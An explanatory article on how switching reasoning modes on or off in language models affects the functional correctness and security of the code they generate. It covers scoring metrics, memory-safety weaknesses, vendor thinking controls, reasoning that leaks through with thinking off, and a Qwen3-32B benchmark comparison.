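# Reasoning modes in language models: what switching thinking on does to the correctness and safety of generated code

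## Thinking, working code and safe code: the basic ideas

Many large language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers call this mode thinking, or reasoning, and users of many current models can switch it on or off or choose how much reasoning the model does. The setting can affect whether generated code does what the user asked for and whether it stays safe when given hostile or malformed input. Code can do what the user asked for and still be unsafe, so researchers measure the two properties separately. Safety here refers to the code, not to whether the model refuses harmful requests.

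### Reasoning traces

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the prompt and every token the model has already written. A model that answers directly starts writing code immediately, and a poor choice in the first lines affects everything after them. With thinking on, the model first writes a reasoning trace, in which it may restate the task, compare methods, draft a function and revise the draft. A marker separates the trace from the final answer, and evaluators grade only the answer. Because the model continues from its own trace, the answer can reuse a draft from it or avoid a mistake identified there.

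The trace can be far longer than the code. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) prints a trace from Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with about 32 billion parameters, which was asked to write a function that returns the two closest numbers in a list. The model produced 7,430 tokens of reasoning, then a correct 12-line answer of 103 tokens. It used 2,923 of the reasoning tokens to revise code, 1,541 to draft it and 1,496 to choose a method. After writing the complete function in the trace, it produced another 211 tokens of checking before it answered. Long reasoning can also cause failure, because a model that reaches its token limit while still reasoning never gives an answer. Huang and colleagues score such a run as an empty solution.

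The practice began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put a few worked examples with written-out steps into the prompt. With eight examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy then known on a set of math word problems. Developers later trained models to write such steps unprompted, among them OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They then built hybrid models, which can answer with or without thinking using one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one way to build such a model, which is to take a model that already reasons and fine-tune it on a mixture of examples with and without traces. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when a user turns thinking off, the software places an empty trace before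 the answer and the model continues from there.

### Testing whether code works and whether it is safe

Functional tests check whether code works by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. They are often unit tests, which exercise one function or a small part of a program. Code can pass these tests and still be unsafe. One task in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) is to write a web page that returns a requested image from a given folder. The unit test checks only that the image is returned, so it accepts either of two library functions, although a visitor could use one of them to request files outside the folder.

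Security needs its own tests, and evaluators mostly use three methods. The first, static analysis, uses rules to find flaws in source code without running it. A typical tool follows data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm, such as a database query or a shell command. Static analysis needs no test inputs and covers code that no test reaches, but a warning does not prove that anything can go wrong.

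A sanitizer is a compiler add-on that inserts checks around a program's memory operations. If one of these operations is invalid when the program runs, the sanitizer stops the program and reports the error. It can only catch errors that occur during a run, so someone has to supply an input that triggers them.

A proof-of-concept input, which is known to trigger a particular vulnerability if the code contains it, solves that problem for one vulnerability at a time. In *SecRepoBench*, Shen, Dilgren and colleagues (2026) take these inputs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source software on automatically generated inputs to find crashes. They remove a piece of code from a real C or C++ project, ask a model to fill the gap, compile the whole project and run it on the input that once crashed it. They count the new code as vulnerable if the program crashes and secure if it doesn't.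 A crash is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but the absence of one rules out only one known route to one known flaw, and the new code may contain other flaws.

Different methods of checking code safety can give different results. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared 8,918 C++ programs written by people and by three open-weight models. Sanitizers flagged 9.3% of the models' compiled programs and 2.6% of the human ones. Cppcheck, a static analysis tool, showed no such gap. It flagged 33% to 46% of the programs from each model and 45% of the human ones, though most of those findings concerned code quality, not security. A third technique, bounded model checking, searches all possible inputs for a violation, up to a fixed number of loop iterations. It agreed with the sanitizers on only 120 of the 657 programs they had flagged. Any claim that one model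 or setting writes safer code therefore depends on the tool used to test it. Static warnings and working exploits can also give different results.

### From test results to scores

The basic score for correctness is pass@1, the share of tasks whose single generated solution passes all functional tests. Many researchers generate several solutions per task to reduce the effect of chance, and Fu and colleagues give the general formula. If a model writes n solutions to a task and c of them are correct, the probability that at least one of k solutions drawn at random is correct is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@k is the average of this probability over all tasks. For k = 1, the expression equals c/n, the fraction of solutions that are correct.

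Secure-pass@1 uses the same formula, but c counts only solutions that pass both the functional and the security tests. Fu and colleagues introduced it because earlier work had scored security alone. The older security rate discarded duplicates and programs that did not compile, then took the secure fraction of the rest, so nine identical vulnerable programs and one secure program would score 50%. A reply containing only comments counted as secure, since code that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. One model with special security training scored 71.91% on the old measure and 29.14% on secure-pass@1.

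The secure share of working code is the fraction of working solutions that are also secure, which is secure-pass@1 divided by pass@1. Suppose a model writes one solution for each of 100 tasks. If 60 solutions work and 36 of those are secure, pass@1 is 60%, secure-pass@1 is 36% and the secure share is 36/60, or 60%. Now suppose that the same model, with thinking on, solves 80 of the tasks and that 44 of those solutions are secure. Pass@1 rises to 80% and secure-pass@1 to 44%, but the secure share falls to 44/80, or 55%. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears in real results.

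| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that work, out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Solutions that work and are secure | 36 | 44 |
| Solutions that work but are insecure | 24 | 36 |
| pass@1 | 60% | 80% |
| secure-pass@1 | 36% | 44% |
| Secure share of working code | 60% | 55% |

In these results, turning thinking on raises secure-pass@1 but lowers the secure share. This is better for a team that wants as many finished, safe functions as possible, but a developer who accepts whatever passes the unit tests ends up with 36 insecure programs instead of 24.

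Shen and colleagues report a real case in which both scores rose but the secure share fell, although the change was the addition of a framework, not thinking. OpenAI's GPT-5 on its own reached 54.1% pass@1 and 39.3% secure-pass@1, a secure share of about 73%. Inside OpenHands, a framework that lets a model explore the whole code repository, it reached 79.6% and 51.3%, a secure share of about 64%.

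The share of working programs that are secure can fall without the model becoming more careless, because the shares with thinking on and off cover different sets of tasks. In the invented example, the model with thinking on might solve the original 60 tasks exactly as before, 36 of them securely, and add 20 harder ones, 8 of them securely. The total would then be 44 secure programs out of 80. But the total would be the same if the model now solved only 30 of the original 60 securely and 14 of the 20 new ones. Distinguishing these cases requires results for individual tasks. Comparing the two settings only on tasks that both solve removes the problem, but it leaves out the harder tasks, where thinking might matter most.

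In *SEEK*, Gadey, Tohn and colleagues (2026) report a score called Secure@Pass1, which also measures the security of working code but is calculated differently. For each task, they take the fraction of working solutions that are secure, or zero if no solution worked, and then average over all tasks. With one solution per task, this average would equal secure-pass@1, which is 36% in the example above, rather than the 60% from dividing secure-pass@1 by pass@1. They use five solutions per task, which makes the difference smaller. For Qwen3.6-35B without their added security help, they report a Secure@Pass1 of 65.1%, while dividing its secure-pass@1 by its pass@1 gives 71.7%. They also switched off the reasoning modes of all the models they tested, so their scores don't show how the models perform with thinking on.

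### Memory safety

Much of the security of C and C++ programs depends on memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory outside what it has validly allocated. Neither language checks this automatically. The following C function is meant to return 1 if the number x occurs in an array of n numbers, and 0 otherwise.

```c
int contains(const int *a, int n, int x) {
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++)
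        if (a[i] == x) return 1;
    return 0;
}
```

C numbers the elements of an array from 0, so the last valid position is n − 1. The loop goes on to n; its condition should have been `i < n`. Suppose the array holds 3, 5 and 8. A unit test that searches for 5 passes, and the loop ends before it reads past the array. A test that searches for 9 makes the function read a fourth number from the memory just after the array. Unless that number is also 9, the function returns 0, which is the right answer, and the test passes.

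A sanitizer would report nothing on the search for 5, but on the search for 9 it would stop the program at a four-byte read beyond the array. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, the manual for a widely used sanitizer, shows that an error report gives the type of error, whether the program was reading or writing and how many bytes, the line of source code, and where the program had allocated the memory. The sanitizer exits at the first error, so one report doesn't show how many more there are. Its checks typically halve a program's speed.

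The function above makes an out-of-bounds access, the first of the main types of memory error. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that gives each type of software flaw a number. *CWE-125*, the entry for out-of-bounds reads, includes a function that checks whether an index is too large but not whether it is negative. The best-known real case of an out-of-bounds read is Heartbleed, in which a false length in a message made a program return memory that could include private cryptographic keys. An out-of-bounds write can do more damage because it overwrites other data.

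A use-after-free error occurs when a program frees a block of memory, returning it to the system, but keeps the pointer, the variable that holds the block's address, and later uses it again. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-416*, code that handles an error frees a block, and a logging call further down still tries to print from it. By then another part of the program may be using the block, so the error can corrupt data, crash the program or, if an attacker has placed data there, run the attacker's code.

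Integer overflow in an allocation size starts as an arithmetic mistake. To work out how much memory it needs, a program multiplies the number of items by the size of each, and the product is too large for the type that stores it. MITRE's *CWE-190* gives an example from OpenSSH 3.3, a program for secure remote login. With 1,073,741,824 items of 4 bytes each, the product is 2 to the power of 32, which a 32-bit number stores as 0. The program allocates an empty block and then writes past it in a loop.

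Language models produce this pattern too. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found memory requests of the form `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, with no check on n, in code from all seven models they tested. They founded the company behind the analysis tool they used. Their proof that the pattern is exploitable assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit machine, multiplying a positive 32-bit count by four cannot overflow the size, so the danger depends on the platform and the type of n.

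Other programming languages avoid most of these errors by design. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, calls moving to such languages the most comprehensive remedy. New code in existing C and C++ projects can rarely be written in another language, so the model has to get the bounds right itself.

### Three ways to compare thinking with no thinking

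In a same-weights comparison, the evaluator gives one hybrid model the same tasks twice, once with thinking on and once with it off. Huang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, which has an official switch. They also tested models that always reason, such as QwQ-32B, but did not try to suppress their reasoning with prompts, because they considered this different from a true off setting.

Other studies compare separately trained models. Some developers publish "thinking" and "instruct" versions of a model under nearly the same name, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3 often serve as a similar pair. Because the weights also differ, if the thinking version writes safer code, the cause may be the reasoning trace or something the model learned in the extra training and would have shown without a trace.

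The least controlled design sorts unrelated models into a reasoning group and a non-reasoning group, then compares the two. Shen and colleagues conclude from a comparison of this kind that reasoning models outperform the rest. Their reasoning group includes GPT-5, and the other group includes Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model. The models also differ in developer and training data, so any of these differences could explain a gap between the groups.

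Only the same-weights comparison isolates the effect of thinking, and only if the evaluator keeps everything else equal, including the method of picking each token, which is easy to overlook. Shen and colleagues had the non-reasoning models always take the most probable token, but the reasoning models sampled at their default settings because they do not offer that control. This difference may affect the results. Fu and colleagues tested seven open models with two sampling methods, and for six of them secure-pass@1 was higher with one method than with the other, even though the weights and tasks were the same.

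## How thinking is switched on and off, and what remains when it is off

Comparing the same weights with thinking on and off requires a model that can answer both ways. As of late 2026, the flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic always think, and users can change only how much. Some of these companies' smaller models still let users turn thinking off, as do open-weight hybrid models such as Qwen3. Even with thinking off, a model may still reason in its answer.

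### Four kinds of control

The simplest control is an on/off switch. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the one in Qwen3, where the user ends the query with a slash command meaning "think" or "no think". After the "no think" command, the answer follows an empty trace. Software for other open-weight models often passes the choice as a flag, `enable_thinking`, which works only if the model supports it. According to Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models, GLM-5.3 ignores the flag and always reasons, so an evaluator who set it to false would mislabel results produced with thinking as results produced without it.

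A thinking budget caps the length of the trace. According to Google Cloud, if a user sets no budget on Gemini 2.5, the model adjusts how much it reasons, up to 8,192 tokens. The 2025 edition of Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, states that a budget of 0 turns thinking off. Both Google and Anthropic have since moved away from budgets. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced graded levels as the new control. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and every Claude 5 model reject any request that contains a budget.

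Reasoning effort is a graded setting. OpenAI's levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, and each model accepts some of them. The level influences how much a model reasons but doesn't set an exact amount, so a model still uses fewer tokens on an easy task than on a hard one. Anthropic's effort setting is broader and affects how much work Claude puts into the whole response, including the visible text. Changing Claude's effort from low to high therefore changes more than the reasoning trace. OpenAI also has a separate setting called "reasoning mode", with the options standard and pro. Pro does more work at the same effort level, and neither option turns thinking off.

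The fourth kind of control leaves the decision to the model. In what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, Claude decides for each request whether to think and how much. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, at high effort levels Claude almost always thinks, but at lower levels it may skip thinking on simpler problems. *Reasoning as a Resource* (Li and Wang, 2025), a position paper on code generation, describes two systems trained to make this choice, AdaCoT and AdaptThink, and reports that they match the accuracy of constant reasoning with 50% to 70% fewer tokens.

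When thinking is adaptive, a run with thinking "on" may include tasks for which the model wrote no trace, and these would tend to be the tasks that look easy. A short function with a hidden security trap can look easy too, so thinking could be absent where it might have helped.

### Defaults on current models

The table shows what happens when a request contains no thinking setting, and whether the user can turn thinking off. The default effort levels for Claude come from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a page that compares that model with its successors. The Google rows follow the current edition of *Gemini thinking*, which does not list Gemini 4.

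| Model | Default | Can the user turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | On, high effort | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | On, medium effort | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | On, high effort | Only the thinking before the answer, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On, medium effort | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | On | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | On, medium effort | Yes |
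| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On, high level | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | On, medium level | No off level; the lowest is "low" |

Sonnet 5.5 is unusual in that it rejects the ordinary off setting but accepts another that removes the thinking that comes before the answer. With this setting, it can still write short progress notes between tool calls. When it uses no tools, the response contains only the answer.

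Defaults have also changed from one version to the next. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 reasoned at medium effort unless the user chose another level, while GPT-5.1 did no reasoning by default, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 went back to medium, though GPT-5.6 users could still choose "none". With Claude, a request with no thinking setting runs Opus 4.8 without thinking and Opus 5 with it. A researcher who reruns an old script and changes only the model's name may therefore switch thinking on or off without noticing.

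Software between the evaluator and the model can change the setting as well. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes requests to models from many developers. For Gemini 3 models, the gateway's shared effort setting maps "low" to low and every other level, including "medium", to high.

### How the trace is kept apart from the answer

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read everything it writes, including the full trace. The large developers' services separate the reasoning from the answer and withhold the full trace. Claude's responses contain thinking blocks followed by text blocks. A different model writes the summary that appears in a thinking block, and on current Claude models this summary is hidden by default. OpenAI returns no reasoning text but reports how many reasoning tokens the model used. Google returns an encrypted record of the reasoning and, on request, a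 summary.

Thinking may have been on even if an evaluator sees no reasoning in the output. For Claude, Anthropic advises checking whether the response contains thinking blocks, which are present even when their text is hidden. If adaptive thinking skipped the request, the response contains no thinking block.

This check matters because some test setups turn thinking off by accident. Evaluators sometimes require a model to return its code through a tool call so that a program can read it easily. On the Claude models that accept both adaptive thinking and a forced tool call, including Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, the response then starts with the call and contains no thinking. A coding agent can cause the same problem by changing the thinking setting between a tool call and its result. The service then runs that request without thinking and reports no error.

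### When the token limit comes first

Users can also limit the total length of a response. At all three companies this limit covers both the trace and the answer, whereas a thinking budget caps only the trace and leaves room for an answer. Generation stops when the response reaches the total limit, even in the middle of the trace, so the user may pay for the reasoning and receive no answer. Google notes that lowering this limit does not reduce how much reasoning the model plans to do.

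OpenAI says the reasoning for one response can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer. A limit that is ample for direct answers can be far too low with thinking on. The Qwen3-32B run described earlier used 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 103-token answer, so it would have produced no code under a limit of 4,096 tokens.

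A run that hits the token limit before giving an answer fails every test. This lowers both pass@1 and secure-pass@1, so thinking appears to make the model worse at programming. The task also drops out of the secure share of working code, because a missing answer is not working code. If long traces are most common on hard tasks, the secure share with thinking on covers an easier set of tasks than it would with a higher limit.

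### Other things that change with the mode

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, and many evaluators use this setting to make results repeatable. Older Claude models, such as Sonnet 4.5, accept it with thinking off but reject it with thinking on. An evaluator who uses 0 with thinking off therefore has to use the default with thinking on, so the two runs differ in temperature as well as thinking. Fu and colleagues found that the sampling method alone can change secure-pass@1.

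Newer Claude models can only be run at the default temperature, with thinking on or off. This removes the temperature mismatch between modes on models that still have an off setting, such as Haiku 5.5, but evaluators can no longer make the output repeatable and have to average over several runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature setting while reasoning, according to LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to different models.

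Turning thinking off can also cause faults that have little to do with reasoning quality. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 without thinking occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text or leaves internal formatting tags in its answer. Haiku 5.5 without thinking can skip a necessary tool call if the user has also asked for output in a fixed data format. In a coding test, a stray tag in a source file can stop the program from compiling, so the task counts as a failure even if the rest of the code is correct.

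### Reasoning that continues with thinking off

With Qwen3, the evaluator controls the prompt, the temperature and the token limit, and can read everything the model writes. The off setting itself remains a problem. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, and compared it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. The tests used MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and AIME24, the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition in 2024. The paper also reports the total number of times that words typical of reasoning traces, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", appeared across all answers.

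| | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24: accuracy | 63.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |
| AIME24: average tokens | 11,395 | 4,062 | 1,729 |
| AIME24: reflective words | 12,184 | 184 | 0 |
| MATH500: accuracy | 92.8% | 82.9% | 59.9% |
| MATH500: average tokens | 4,384 | 958 | 703 |
| MATH500: reflective words | 83,703 | 646 | 0 |

The switch largely works. On AIME24, turning thinking off removes about two thirds of the text and more than 98% of the reflective words, and accuracy falls by 39 percentage points. But the answers with thinking off are still more than twice as long as the older model's. In one of them, Qwen3-8B leaves the trace empty, then writes "Wait" and that something is not correct partway through its visible solution, and ends with the wrong number.

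*Path-Lock Expert*, from the same group, repeated the count in a separate run. Qwen3-8B produced 113 reflective tokens over all its MATH500 answers with thinking off, and 154,670 with thinking on. The control, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again produced none, which shows that these words are not simply a normal part of solving mathematics problems.

Counting rare words could understate the reasoning, so the researchers also asked another model, GPT-OSS-20B, to classify the answers. It found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of the thinking-off answers from three Qwen3 models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt in the published example tells the model to reason step by step, and with thinking off it can only do so in the answer. The classifier also found no reasoning in the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 703 tokens on MATH500. Answers of that length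 would normally contain worked steps, so it is unclear what the classifier counted as reasoning.

The two models also differ in age and training, and either could explain part of the gap. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports a better-controlled experiment that starts from one base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base. One version was trained only on direct answers, and another, the hybrid, on a mixture of direct answers and answers with traces. On MATH500 with thinking off, the hybrid averaged 2,971 tokens and scored 77.4%, while the direct-answer version averaged 430 tokens and scored 53.1%. The hybrid wrote 64,622 reflective words and the other version none. Because the versions differ mainly in their training examples, this is the strongest evidence that learning to think changes how a model behaves with thinking off.

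### Why it happens and how to reduce it

Developers train a hybrid model's weights on both reasoning traces and direct answers, and the examples with traces are many times longer. Wang and colleagues suggest that these longer examples dominate training, so the model learns to reason well but learns less reliably when to answer directly. They call this a plausible interpretation and have not tested it directly.

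They did test four changes to the training, each of which shortened the thinking-off answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500:

- Using 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 cut the average from 2,214 tokens to 776.
- Taking the direct answers and the traces from different questions cut it from 1,438 to 943, with 40,000 examples.
- Using two direct answers for each trace, instead of roughly equal numbers, cut it from 1,086 to 761.
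- Training on traces alone first, and on the mixture afterwards, cut it from 2,214 to 870, with 20,000 examples.

Qwen3's developers already used the last of these methods, and their models still leak reasoning when thinking is off. Shorter answers can also be less accurate. In the two-stage test with 20,000 examples, accuracy with thinking off fell from 60.1% to 47.3%. The study's final recipe combines two-stage training with more data. On MATH500, it cut reflective words from 5,917 to 522 without lowering accuracy. On a set of science and technology questions, however, accuracy with thinking off fell from 81.0% to 60.6%, so some of the leaked reasoning was evidently useful.

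*Path-Lock Expert* changes the model's structure instead. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In this design, every layer has two feed-forward parts, one for each mode, and the user's command selects which one the model uses for the whole response. The model needs about 1.67 times as much storage but no more computation per token.

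Wang and colleagues compared this design with their earlier training recipe, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On AIME24 with thinking off, the new design reduced reflective words from 6.01 to 0.35 per answer and average length from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens, while accuracy rose from 35.3% to 44.7%. The researchers suspect that the remaining leakage comes from the attention part of the model, which both modes still share.

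### What the mathematics results mean for code

Neither paper tests code, where the amount of leakage may be quite different. Mathematics prompts often call for worked steps, while programming prompts often call for only a function. A model could still reason in prose before the code or in comments inside it. If the evaluator extracts only the code, that prose is not graded, even though the model used it while writing the function.

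The cause of leaked reasoning is more likely to carry over from mathematics to code than the amount, because a hybrid model uses the same weights for both. Any reasoning that leaks into answers with thinking off improves those results, which makes the benefit of thinking look smaller. If a coding test finds no difference between the two settings, the reasoning trace may have been useless, or the model may have reasoned in both. The length of the thinking-off answers helps distinguish these cases.

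Even when nothing leaks, a hybrid model with thinking off keeps whatever it learned from training on reasoning traces. A same-weights comparison, such as Huang and colleagues' test of Qwen3-32B on 866 Python tasks, therefore measures what a user gains by turning thinking on, which may be less than the model gained from learning to reason.

### Step-by-step prompts and plan mode

Thinking developed from the technique of asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, but the two are different. Users can ask any model for steps, and the steps appear in the answer instead of a separate trace. A prompt can also ask for steps when the thinking setting is off, as the prompt in the AIME24 example did. This is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of thinking, because the model writes out reasoning in both conditions.

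Prompted steps can also be specific to programming. Li and Wang describe structured prompting, in which the model lays out the program's control flow, such as its branches and loops, before writing the code. This improves accuracy with a modest increase in tokens, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length.

Plan mode is a feature of coding agents, the programs that let a model edit files and run commands. In plan mode, the agent proposes what it will build, may offer the user options, and waits for approval before it writes code. Plan mode does not determine whether the model thinks.

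Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* (2026) compared plan mode with the default mode for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5. Each model built the same document-sharing website once in each mode, and Sonnet 5 then reviewed all six programs for security flaws. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 think by default, so for those two the comparison was probably between thinking with and without a plan.

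All six programs let any logged-in user open other people's documents. The other results were mixed. GPT-5.5 did better with a plan. Its default version could reveal working password-reset codes, while its planned version ranked second-best of the six. Composer 2.5 did worse with a plan, because its planned version used a fixed secret key written in the code if the operator had not set one. Anyone who knew that key could log in as an administrator. Sonnet 5's plan included a security step, but its planned version protected fewer functions against forged requests from other websites than its default version did. With one program per model and mode, these differences could easily be due to chance.

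## Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off on 866 Python tasks

Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on the same 866 Python tasks with thinking on and off, and ran the comparison five times. Thinking helped on one of two sets of short programming exercises, made little or no difference on the other, and more than doubled a very low success rate at fixing real bugs. The tests check whether the code works but not whether it is safe.

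### Tasks and settings

The exercises come from HumanEval Pro (164 tasks) and MBPP Pro (374 tasks). Both build on older collections, HumanEval and MBPP, on which the best models of 2024 scored above 90%. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro*, paired each old exercise with a harder one whose solution has to call the solution to the first. For example, if the first exercise is to find the two closest numbers in a list, the second might ask for the closest pair across many lists. A language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, drafted the harder exercises, and the researchers corrected the reference solutions by hand until all passed their tests. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved 96.2% of HumanEval but only 76.2% of HumanEval Pro. Huang and colleagues reran the reference solutions and dropped four MBPP Pro tasks whose solutions failed.

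The other 328 tasks are real bugs from BugsInPy, a collection of 501 bugs in 17 open-source Python projects. Most of the excluded bugs had tests that ran too long or an official fix that did not pass. The prompt usually contains the faulty function, the test command and, where BugsInPy supplies it, the code of a failing test. The model gets one attempt to return a corrected function and cannot run anything before it answers.

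Both modes used the same settings. The temperature was 0.6, and the prompt, trace and answer together could take up to 32,768 tokens. The researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each so that every model in the study would fit on one graphics processor. They counted traces that never closed as empty answers.

Using the same settings in both modes isolates the effect of thinking, but these settings suit thinking better. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also uses a temperature of 0.6 with thinking on. With thinking off, it uses 0.7, chooses from a narrower range of likely tokens and adds a penalty for repetition. Qwen3-32B may therefore have done slightly worse with thinking off than it would have with those settings. *Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (2026), a study of code for animations, ran each mode of Qwen3-14B with its recommended settings. That comparison is closer to what users get, but it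 changes the settings as well as the mode.

### Accuracy and token cost

The table shows averages over the five runs. The fifth column shows how many runs had a statistically significant difference between the two settings.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Thinking off | Thinking on | Significant runs | Median trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1% | 76.5% | 2 of 5 | 3,318 tokens |
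| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1% | 69.5% | 0 of 5 | 2,221 tokens |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4 of 5 | 3,469 tokens |

On HumanEval Pro, Qwen3-32B scored higher with thinking on in all five runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain was 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points. On MBPP Pro, it scored lower with thinking on in one run, and the interval was −0.8 to 3.6 points, which is compatible with either no effect or a gain of three points.

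With thinking on, Qwen3-32B solves on average about 9 more tasks on HumanEval Pro, 5 more on MBPP Pro and 14 more on BugsInPy. If every task used the median number of thinking tokens, each additional solved task would take about 61,000 tokens on HumanEval Pro, 159,000 on MBPP Pro and 79,000 on BugsInPy.

One possible reason for the small gain on MBPP Pro is that many failures there have little to do with reasoning. When Yu and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, o1-mini's score on MBPP Pro rose from 68.3% to 81.2%. The score of GPT-4o, which does not write a reasoning trace, rose from 70.9% to 80.2%. A single example adds little programming knowledge, but it shows what kind of answer the tests expect. Thinking longer about the same prompt will not necessarily correct a misunderstanding of what the tests expect. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

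The comparison also included three models that always reason: QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Models with longer reasoning traces were not reliably more accurate. On HumanEval Pro, these three and Qwen3-32B with thinking on all scored between 76.0% and 77.1%, although Qwen3-32B's median trace was about a third longer than the others'. On MBPP Pro, QwQ-32B (67.5%) and R1-Distill-Llama-70B (65.7%) scored below Qwen3-32B with thinking off. Their weights differ from Qwen3-32B's, so these lower scores are not evidence that thinking reduces accuracy.

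On BugsInPy, the scores amount to roughly 11 bugs fixed with thinking off and 26 with it on. All four reasoning models averaged below 8%. The format may explain part of the low scores, because the model is given little of the surrounding project and returns a single function, while some of the official fixes change up to three files. Huang and colleagues do not separate these causes, and they warn against treating the low scores as proof that reasoning cannot help with bug fixing.

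### The McNemar test and the five-run average

A gain of 5.4 points on HumanEval Pro was significant in only two of five runs, but the interval for the average excludes zero. The results differ because the two calculations account for different kinds of random variation.

Within each run, the researchers used the exact McNemar test, which suits paired results. The test uses only the tasks that the model solves in one setting but not the other, because the rest don't show which setting is better. If thinking had no effect, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either setting. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

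The next table shows two invented runs on 164 tasks. In both, the model solves 125 tasks with thinking on and 116 with it off.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both settings | 106 | 113 |
| Solved only with thinking on | 19 | 12 |
| Solved only with thinking off | 10 | 3 |
| Solved in neither | 29 | 36 |
| p-value | 0.14 | 0.035 |

Pass@1 is identical in the two runs, but only run B's result is statistically significant. In run A, 29 tasks flip between pass and fail, 19 in one direction and 10 in the other. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven. In run B, only 15 tasks flip, and their split of 12 to 3 would be much rarer by chance.

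Many flips have nothing to do with thinking, because at a temperature of 0.6 a model may solve a borderline task on one attempt and fail it on the next with the same setting. These flips go in both directions and can hide a real gain in a single run, but they largely cancel out when researchers average several runs. The interval for HumanEval Pro implies that the gain varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The average of five gains therefore has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which puts the observed average of 5.4 about five standard errors above zero.

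*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how much this matters for the original HumanEval, which also has 164 tasks. A paired comparison typically needs a difference of about 8 points to reach significance with one answer per task from each model, but only 2 to 4 points when many answers are averaged. The gain Huang and colleagues measured falls between these two thresholds.

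Their interval still doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. All five runs used the same 164 exercises, and another 164 of the same kind might have given a larger or smaller gain. Reducing this uncertainty requires more tasks rather than more runs. The interval is good evidence that thinking helps Qwen3-32B on HumanEval Pro, but weaker evidence that it helps on Python exercises in general.

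### What the model writes in its traces

To find out what the models used the extra tokens for, the researchers split traces into short segments and labeled each by its main purpose, using six categories they had developed on a separate set of traces. The main sample had 104 traces from the four reasoning models, half from code generation and half from bug fixing, with 3,943 segments in all.

In code generation, 43.0% of the segments chose or planned an approach, 34.3% checked a proposed answer and 17.1% worked out what the task required. The models often alternated between planning and checking, and 60% of the moves out of checking went back to planning. In bug fixing, 46.1% of the segments looked for the cause of the failure, 37.1% planned a repair and only 4.8% checked anything. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models used the failing test mainly to locate the fault rather than to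 check the repair.

These percentages are rough. The two main annotators gave the same label to 68.6% of the segments and settled the rest by discussion with a third. To keep the work manageable, the sample excludes every trace longer than 3,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B's median trace was longer than that on both HumanEval Pro and BugsInPy, so most of its traces on those benchmarks were left out. Revision may be more common across all traces than in the sample. Revising and announcing the final answer together made up only 5.6% of code-generation segments, but revising code took 39% of the tokens in the 7,430-token trace described earlier.

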